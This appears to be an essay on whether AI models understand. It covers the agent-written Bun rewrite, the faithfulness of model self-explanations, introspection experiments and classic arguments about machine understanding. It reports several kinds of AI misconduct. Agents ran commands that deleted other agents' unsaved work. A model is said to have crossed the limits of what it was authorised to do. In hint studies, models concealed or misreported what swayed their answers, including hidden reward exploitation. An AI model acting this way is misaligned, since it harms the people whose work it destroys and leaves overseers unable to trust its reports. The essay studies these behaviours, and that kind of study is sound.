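Gemma2 is now an old model, and pressing a button 50 times is a short task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

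These figures measure how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model worked. A model with a 16-hour limit fails about half the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

It is still hard to complete such tasks by luck. If a task involved 100 decisions and any mistake ruined it, an agent would have to get each decision right about 99.3% of the time to finish half its attempts (0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). Real agents can make more mistakes than that and still finish, because they can notice and correct them, but doing so is also a way of using information. So a model's behavior within one task can be stable enough to reach a distant goal, even though rewording a question may change what it does. This is some of the evidence needed to answer Goldstein and Levinstein's second question.

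In May 2026, AI agents completed a much larger task, rewriting Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of worrying about crashes caused by memory-handling mistakes, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year for the work, which the agents, running mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did in 11 days.

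Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. The agents then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Agents then fixed the code until it compiled and passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

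One bug the reviewing agents caught involved closing a pipe, a channel that carries data between programs. The new code called a library function that would close the pipe a moment later, but then released the pipe's memory immediately. The library would have used the released memory and then tried to release it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewing agent explained what would go wrong and proposed a correct fix.

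Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. There is some independent confirmation of his statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already used the Rust version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, along with the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. This shows that the port works well enough for people to use, but not how many bugs remain or how much of the success was due to Sumner.

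### What the port of Bun indicates

The agents couldn't have copied the result from their training, because no Rust version of Bun existed. But they had the Zig version to translate from, so they didn't have to invent a design. Bender and Koller suggest that accurate translation between languages might not require understanding either one. But the agent that reviewed the pipe did more than translate. It worked out what would happen when the program ran, explained why that was a problem, and used the explanation to fix it. On this one point, it passed both the test of use and the test of explanation. Sumner picked the example, so it doesn't show how often the agents did this well.

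Bender and Koller's main argument is also weaker for software than for bears. They say that words can be about abstract things such as computer file systems, and they accept that a learner who can interpret a program's tests would have some access to what the program means. The agents working on Bun could run the code and see what it did, while the octopus could never throw a coconut. So even someone who accepts the octopus argument can agree that these agents understood something about the code, though it wouldn't follow that they understood anything about bears.

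Besides the language model, the system that succeeded included the compiler, the tests, the written guide, the reviewing agents and Sumner. An agent that misunderstood a piece of code could often find out from a failed test, and an agent with no memory of earlier sessions could read the guide. The narrowest claim that fits the evidence is that the whole system understood how Bun's code behaves well enough to reproduce that behavior in another language. It is much less clear how much of this understanding belongs to the model alone, and some philosophers would also want to know what is going on inside the model.

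### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

Agents this capable can also do things that nobody wants. Soon after the translation of Bun began, several agents ran commands that can set aside or delete other agents' unsaved work. They probably hadn't taken into account that others were using the same files. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, and the work went on.

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. It isn't clear from the reported reason whether the model failed to grasp where the limits were or grasped them and crossed them anyway.

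The model failed the test of use if it didn't grasp the limits, but it may have passed if it grasped them and crossed them anyway, like a reckless skater who knows the ice is thin. Clearer instructions might help a model that doesn't know where a limit is, but a model that knows and doesn't keep to it needs different training or less access.

To tell whether a model doesn't understand a limit or understands it but disregards it, a tester could give the model a list of possible actions, including unfamiliar ones, and ask which it is allowed to take. If it sorts them correctly but crosses the limit whenever that would help it finish a task, it probably understands the limit. The model might also understand the limit but lose track of it during a task, just as Gemma2 could calculate the right answer and then lose track of it a few lines later. So the tester should also ask in the middle of a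 task, just before the model acts. If the question alone keeps the model within its limits, it probably already knew them but had failed to apply them.

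## Whether a model's explanation of its own answer is true

It is natural to ask a model why it crossed a limit, but its explanation of its own behavior can be false even when it knows the subject well. This can happen even with simple addition.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, what 36 + 59 is. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method that schools teach:

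1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15.
2. Carry the 1.
3. Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

The network had apparently done something else. It ran two calculations side by side and then combined them:

1. One calculation estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and put the total somewhere near 92.
2. The other worked out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5.
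3. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

This method doesn't need a carry because the estimate already accounts for the tens. The estimate can be off by a few units because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are much further from 92.

To find this out, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, because a single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. The substitute was made up of 30 million "features", which are often easier to interpret. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums made each feature active. One feature, for example, responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could then draw a diagram of the calculation by tracing which features fed into which.

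The substitute is only an approximation, so the researchers checked the diagram by interfering with the real model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the same tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. The feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in unexpected contexts. It helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

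Haiku's explanation was partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1. They point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learned to add through whatever internal changes made its answers more accurate. Nothing in that process ensured that its explanations would match its method. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, the model seems to have given a plausible explanation from common knowledge.

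This evidence comes from one sum and one old model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Haiku also explained its answer only after giving it. If it had first written out the carrying as a chain of thought, those steps could have determined the answer, and the same explanation might have been true.

### Planting a hint

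A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the answer. Researchers can rarely trace those factors inside the network, so they usually introduce one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

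Yanda Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test two models trained to reason at length, giving them six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where a hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young then ran a larger version, with 498 multiple-choice questions from academic tests, on 12 reasoning models that he describes as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The five hints that consisted of added text caused 10,276 switches. For each switch, Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether it relied on the hint. The models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't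 reliably more faithful.

The type of hint also made a big difference. The last column of the table gives the results of a second procedure, which counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained certain key phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models:

| What the hint claims | Switches | Acknowledged (Claude's judgment) | Acknowledged (key phrases first) |
|---|---|---|---|
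| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor are so far apart because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. A model might write that the professor favours B, go through some chemistry, and conclude that B is right. This explanation counts as faithful under the key-phrase method because it mentions the professor. But it is misleading if it presents the chemistry as the whole reason when the model would have chosen C without the hint. Claude's stricter judgment seems closer to what people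 want to know, although Claude can also make mistakes.

The lowest figure in the table is probably too low. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch after any change to the question, and it then has no hint to acknowledge. The sixth kind of hint just moved the intended wrong answer to the top of the list, and it caused only 186 switches. If a similar number of switches happened by chance with every hint, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 in the first row. Leaving them out would raise the rate in that row from about 35% to about 50% but would hardly change the last row.

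DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. The increase doesn't show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possibly a later version of the model. The hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, which made it hard to ignore. A rate from one of these experiments therefore measures how often a model acknowledges certain hints, and is weak evidence of how often its explanations are true in general.

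Users may also see less than the judges saw. In a rough keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and never in its final answer. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. They may, but they were also instructed to select one answer, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

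### Other ways to check

A planted hint is artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. Suppose a model says yes both when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine and when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe. It can't have based both answers on the rivers' lengths, and a general bias towards "yes" is a more likely cause. Models trained to reason at length did better on tests like this but still weren't entirely faithful.

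Researchers have also altered a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answer didn't depend on the written steps. But a person who notices a slip in her notes will also ignore it and get the right answer, which doesn't show that the notes misrepresent her reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that tests of faithfulness compare a model's outputs with one another and don't measure what happens inside it.

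Another method tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and says that the applicant's income is too low. A reader would expect it to approve the same application with a much higher income, and to give the same verdict if only the applicant's address changed. A tester can put these cases to the model and count how often the reader is right. The tester should also compare the reader with someone who was told the decision but not the explanation, because some cases are easy to guess. If the model had based its decision on the address, the explanation would make the reader's predictions worse.

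An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. Anyone who believes that Haiku carries the 1 will predict that it can also add 47 and 38, and will probably be right. The false explanation would mislead them mainly about the model's mistakes. People who carry sometimes forget to, so they may answer 85 to 36 + 59, but they wouldn't make that mistake with 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. A model that relies on an estimate could be off by ten on either sum. So predicting other answers is a good test of whether an explanation is useful, but testing whether it is true requires cases where the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

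### When models do know something about themselves

Models can sometimes predict their own behavior better than other models can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the first models' behavior from the same data. The first models predicted their own behavior more accurately than the other models did, and their predictions changed when further training changed that behavior. Because both groups learned from the same data, the difference suggests that a model has some access to itself that other models lack.

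Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) that models can also describe habits that nobody has described to them. For example, a model they had trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure, although the training examples never mentioned this.

Training can improve a model's explanations too. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing methods for inspecting networks to find, for instance, which words in a prompt had influenced an answer. They then trained models on tens of thousands of correct explanations, and the models learned to explain new cases to some extent. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other was much more capable. So Haiku may have described its arithmetic incorrectly partly because nobody had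 trained it to describe it correctly.

None of these results shows a model noticing something inside itself as it happens. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this by changing a model's internal activity. He recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, and added the pattern to its activity while asking whether it noticed anything.

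Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials when he injected the pattern at the best place and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned dust could infer the word from its own text.

Two controls make lucky guessing unlikely. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. The patterns might also have made it say yes to everything, so he injected them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it didn't say yes any more often. The model also noticed random patterns, but they had to be much stronger, and even then it noticed them on only 9 of 100 trials. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), also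 tells the model that half of the trials are controls, so the question gives it no reason to prefer yes.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied that there was any injected thought, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed. Even the successful answers may be partly made up. The model often said that the thought felt intrusive or unnatural, but the experiment can confirm only that it detected a pattern and named it.

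In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity just before the word, it said that the word was intentional. Its answer must therefore have depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The second answer was wrong, much like the explanations of people who defended a choice of photograph they had never made, but it was wrong because Lindsey had altered that internal state.

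### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an account of which internal states a model can report, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at any moment, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares them to thoughts a person can describe, unlike the brain activity that controls breathing.

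In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Its answer was soccer, but when they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the answer changed to rugby. In 88% of trials like this, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers.

That isn't surprising, since they had chosen the patterns for their effect on what the model says. So they also identified concepts using Lindsey's method, and split the activity for each concept into these patterns and a remainder. Swapping the patterns worked 59% of the time, but swapping the remainder worked only 5% of the time, even though it contained about 93% of the variation. Evidently, a model can store a lot about a concept in a form that it can't report.

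The model also uses the reportable patterns in some of its silent reasoning. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but when the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. On 50 questions of this type, swapping the middle step changed the answer as expected 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. So if the model said that it had thought of a spider first, that would probably be true.

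Some processing doesn't use these patterns. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break its own lines in about the right place, even though no number appears among the reportable patterns. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared among those patterns and the model answered 46. They then replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but the same swap did not affect where it broke the lines.

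This may explain Haiku's mistake about the carry. Perhaps adding two small numbers is like breaking lines, in that the model can't report how it does it and gives the textbook method instead. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 did appear in the right order among the reportable patterns of Opus 4.5. A model might then describe the steps in a long calculation correctly but be wrong about how it did each step. Similarly, a person who works this out in her head can say that she got 21 first but probably not how 21 came to mind.

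However, nobody has tested this on 36 + 59. Swapping small numbers often failed in these experiments, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles such numbers outside the reportable patterns or their method fails to find the right patterns. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### What a false self-explanation shows

A model's false explanation of how it reached an answer can still be a good explanation of why the answer is right. Adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens shows why 36 + 59 is 95, even if Haiku computed the sum another way. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it later, and her proof justifies the theorem even though it doesn't describe how she found it. When Brandom says that speakers must be able to give reasons, he also means reasons that support a claim, whether or not they led the speaker to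 make it. A teacher who wants to know whether Haiku understands addition should therefore ask it why a pupil who answers 85 is wrong, not how it reached 95.

It is fair to expect a model's justifications to affect its answers, even if the model didn't use them to reach those answers at first. The mathematician withdraws her theorem if she finds a gap in the proof. If a model's justifications never affected its answers, they would be more like Ryle's soldier quoting Clausewitz. Claude Sonnet 4's justification did affect its answer when it said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and then reached the right answer while explaining the method.

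The models' behaviour in the hint experiments is harder to excuse. The hints all point to wrong answers, so a model that follows one and then uses chemistry to defend the answer has usually explained the chemistry badly and misreported how it reached the answer. And if it can argue convincingly for whichever answer the professor favours, we learn little from the fact that its argument is convincing. This doesn't show that it fails to understand the chemistry. The models in Young's study got between 68% and 91% of the questions right without hints. A student who knows the right answer may also give it up when a professor disagrees, and then convince herself of the wrong one.

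False self-explanations do more damage to predictions about what a system will do. Someone who reads the argument from chemistry will expect the model to give the same answer tomorrow, but it will change its answer if the professor does. The loan applicant who is told her income is too low may spend a year trying to earn more, which won't help if the model based its decision on her address.

An explanation can be useful evidence without being fully faithful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can help people notice dangerous behavior even if they don't reflect everything that happens inside the model. This is most plausible for hard tasks, because models often need to write down intermediate steps to use them. A plan with 50 steps, for example, is difficult to carry out if none of it appears in the text.

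A model's admission that a hint swayed it is usually better evidence than its silence, though. Suppose a hint sways a model in 30 out of 100 answers, and the model never mentions a hint that didn't sway it. If it acknowledges 70% of the hints that did, it will admit to 21 and stay silent about 9. So 9 of the 79 answers that mention no hint, or about 11%, will still depend on one. If it acknowledges only 35.5%, the figure is about 22%, which is not far below the 30% for all answers.

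Training can make it even less informative when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. According to Young, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit hints for rewards mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. At that rate, the omission is almost no evidence that the model didn't use the hint. A user who suspects that the professor's opinion affected the answer would do better to delete it and ask the question again.

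## Whether the right behaviour is enough for understanding

An observer may catch a model giving a false explanation of its own answer. But suppose a system acted sensibly on what it knew and could truthfully explain and justify everything it said. Some philosophers think it might still understand nothing. John Searle and Ned Block argued for this with imaginary machines that answer every question well.

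### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle disputed the claim that programs like Roger Schank's understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers who are asked whether he ate it assume he didn't, although the story doesn't mention this, and a program can give the same answer.

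Searle imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He has a rule book in English that tells him which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. But Searle doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger, or even that it is a story. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

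The room would pass the test of explanation, since its output could explain why the man in the story stormed out. It may seem to fail the test of use, because it only sends out characters, so Searle considered putting the program in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He argued that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols that meant nothing to him, and that he would move the robot's arm without knowing it.

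According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is wrong to focus on the man, who is only one part of it. The system also includes the rule book and the man's notes. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their head does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the steps in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

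Searle's answer to the systems reply is less convincing than it looks. Suppose someone asks the man in Chinese why the customer left, and he writes the characters for "because his food was burnt". If she then asks him in English, he won't know which customer she means. His Chinese answers depend on the story and his English answers don't, so there may be two systems in his head, only one of which knows the story. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only evidence that a second system understands is that it gives the right answers, and he was disputing that right answers are enough. That objection is fair, but his own argument assumes that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, the man would too, and defenders of the systems reply have no reason to accept that.

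### A machine that stores every reply

Searle's story also leaves open what is in the rule book. Rules for keeping track of who did what in the restaurant would be very different from a list of questions and answers.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing them all in a machine. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. For an hour, it could give reasons and answer hypothetical questions as well as a person. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

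Nobody could build this machine. Even if there were only a million sensible things to type at each turn, ten turns would require about 10⁶⁰ stored replies, and the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. So a real system that converses well on a wide range of subjects must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

Block could accept all this. He claimed that the machine wouldn't understand even if it existed. If he is right, understanding takes more than giving the right replies. Checking whether the machine's replies change when the facts change wouldn't reveal its lack of understanding, because they would change appropriately with whatever people typed. A defender of an ability-based account could point out that the machine would have no replies after the first hour, but Block could then imagine a table that covers a lifetime.

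It seems right that such a machine wouldn't understand what it printed. If so, how a system produces its behaviour matters at least a little. But intuitions about a machine bigger than the planet may not be very reliable, and it is easier to think about a table that somebody could make.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The two programs that Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about are called LOOK-UP and EQUATION. LOOK-UP stores how far an object fell in each of a limited number of times, such as one second and two seconds. EQUATION calculates the distance d from the time t and the strength of gravity g:

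d = 0.5 × g × t²

Chen and colleagues suppose that LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on a test and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's entries come from observation. If the score is all that matters, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

Suppose someone asks how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, and the table covers only whole seconds. EQUATION can calculate 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer. So an ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if it counts the ability to handle new cases.

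The new cases have to be different enough from the old ones. If LOOK-UP's entries for two and three seconds are 19.6 and 44.1 metres, a programmer could have it answer a question about 2.5 seconds by taking the average, which is about 31.9 metres and only 4% too high. A question about the Moon is harder to handle this way. Gravity there is about 1.6 m/s² instead of 9.8, so EQUATION needs one new number to work out that the object would fall 5 metres in 2.5 seconds, while LOOK-UP would need a whole new set of observations. But EQUATION would be badly wrong about a feather falling in air. Chen and colleagues point out that its success in a vacuum may show only that it understands falling in a vacuum.

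On a model-based account, EQUATION's understanding consists in representing how distance depends on time, which it did before anyone asked about 2.5 seconds. Its answer is only evidence of that understanding. A defender of an ability-based account can reply that EQUATION also had the *ability* to answer before anyone asked. The accounts disagree only if two systems have the same abilities but different internal workings, as a person and Block's machine would, or if a system has the right model but can't use it.

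Altered questions are also a common way to check whether a language model has memorised its answers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, answered correctly but often went wrong when the bag was transparent, so it seems to have learned the usual answer to a well-known puzzle. Other researchers found that models made many fewer of these errors when the question stated that the person could see through the bag. Some of the failures may therefore have come from not inferring that the person could see inside, rather than from lacking any idea of what other people believe.

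### An Othello board inside a network

Researchers can also look inside a system for something better than a lookup table. The most famous example is the Othello model, which learned from lists of moves without seeing a board. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly give the colour of any disc.

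*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence that the model keeps track of the board. In one experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model without any game that began with a particular move, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. The model couldn't have memorised those games, but it still made legal moves in them.

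Li's team needed fairly complicated probes to read the board from the network's activity, so the probes might have been computing the board themselves from clues in the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that very simple probes worked almost perfectly if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Storing the board this way makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players in turn.

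The model uses this record of the board to choose its moves, since altering the record changes them, but it may not use the record for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on their own networks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained each network further on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. Different games can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board would give those games the same label.

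The researchers scored each network on how well it treated identical boards alike and how well it told different boards apart, with 1 as a perfect score on each. A transformer (the usual design for language models) that had learned Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. One that had never learned Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Four other kinds of network got better at treating identical boards alike after learning Othello, but they also got worse at telling different ones apart.

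The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. They had apparently learned about as much of the board as they needed to pick a legal move. This is consistent with the earlier results, which show that the model uses a representation of the board for the task it learned. But it suggests that the model understands the board more narrowly than a human player, who could also say which side has more discs.

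### Taxi routes and planets

A network can also do well on familiar tasks when its model of the world is plainly wrong. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It predicted routes well, but Chen and colleagues report that the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. The network also made many more mistakes when the researchers forced it to take detours, so the false map affected its behaviour once the task changed.

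Vafa and colleagues found something similar with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, even for solar systems it hadn't seen (R² above 0.9999, where the maximum is 1).

The researchers then tested whether it had discovered gravity. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is:

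F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force for planets in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the correct values. Its predictions were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find which law its predictions followed.

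Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same however far it was from its sun. When the researchers used a system that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

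So the network passed a demanding test of prediction without having learned the law behind the orbits. But the researchers exposed this failure by giving it a new task, which means the network isn't an example of a system that does everything right and still fails to understand. Understanding of orbits can also be partial. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses long before Newton explained why, and someone who knew only Kepler's laws would also fail the question about forces.

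Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the way Vafa and colleagues set up the task was partly to blame. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. It never fully learned which positions were close together, so it couldn't work out distances accurately, let alone forces.

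Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the positions in training so that the networks learned to cope with their own mistakes. What a network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Past positions available | How well a probe could read the force (R²) | How well a probe could read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
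| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network that can see 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. With only two positions, it has to do something closer to Newton's method. Over a short time Δt, the planet roughly repeats its last step and also moves slightly towards the sun:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

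Here a is the acceleration towards the sun, which is proportional to the force. To use this method, the network has to estimate a from the planet's position.

The networks that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because small errors affected them less. Dr Benchmark would presumably say that they understood orbits better. Dr Decode would prefer the networks that tracked the force, since Kepler's laws follow from Newton's but not the other way round. Liu and colleagues side with Dr Decode and speculate that a network that tracks the force would do better in situations unlike its training. That is plausible, but they don't report testing it, so the evidence so far leaves the two scientists disagreeing much as they did about LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

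### From memorised sums to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz think understanding means grasping connections, and describe three tiers of it in language models. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a network connects different signs of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in many languages. When researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

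The next tier up is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the network connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, or tracks changing facts, as the Othello model does. In the highest tier, principled understanding, the network finds a rule that connects many facts. The main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition.

Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's "clock" had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 is 13 (126 − 113). There are 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113), and the training data included only some of them.

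It began by memorising. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, just as LOOK-UP would. After about 10,000 passes through the same sums, its accuracy on the ones it hadn't seen rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network and found that it now calculated the answers, roughly as follows:

1. It turns each number into an angle, with a full circle standing for 113. So 55 becomes about 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes about 226.2 degrees.
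2. It combines the angles using a rule from trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, and a similar rule for the sine. The total is 401.4 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4 degrees. That is the angle for 13, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer differs by zero degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

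One circle isn't precise enough, because 12 and 14 are only about 3 degrees away from 13 and both score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles, on which the numbers turn at different speeds, and adds the scores. The table shows how this helps, using just two circles and speeds chosen for illustration:

| Possible answer | Normal speed | 40 times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
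| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

13 and 14 are almost indistinguishable on the slow circle, and 13 and 30 are almost indistinguishable on the fast circle, but 13 clearly stands out when the two circles are combined.

At different points in training, the researchers switched off either the memorised answers or the circuit that did the calculation. They found that the circuit had formed before the network did well on new sums, and that accuracy on these rose only as the network lost its memorised answers. It lost them because the training penalised large internal numbers, and a single rule needs fewer of these than storing thousands of separate answers does.

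For a while, the network contained a working rule but still gave wrong answers to new sums. It may already have understood modular addition on a purely model-based account, but on an ability-based account it didn't yet, much like the person whose brain encodes the law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. It seems most natural to say that the network had acquired the means to answer new sums but couldn't yet use them reliably.

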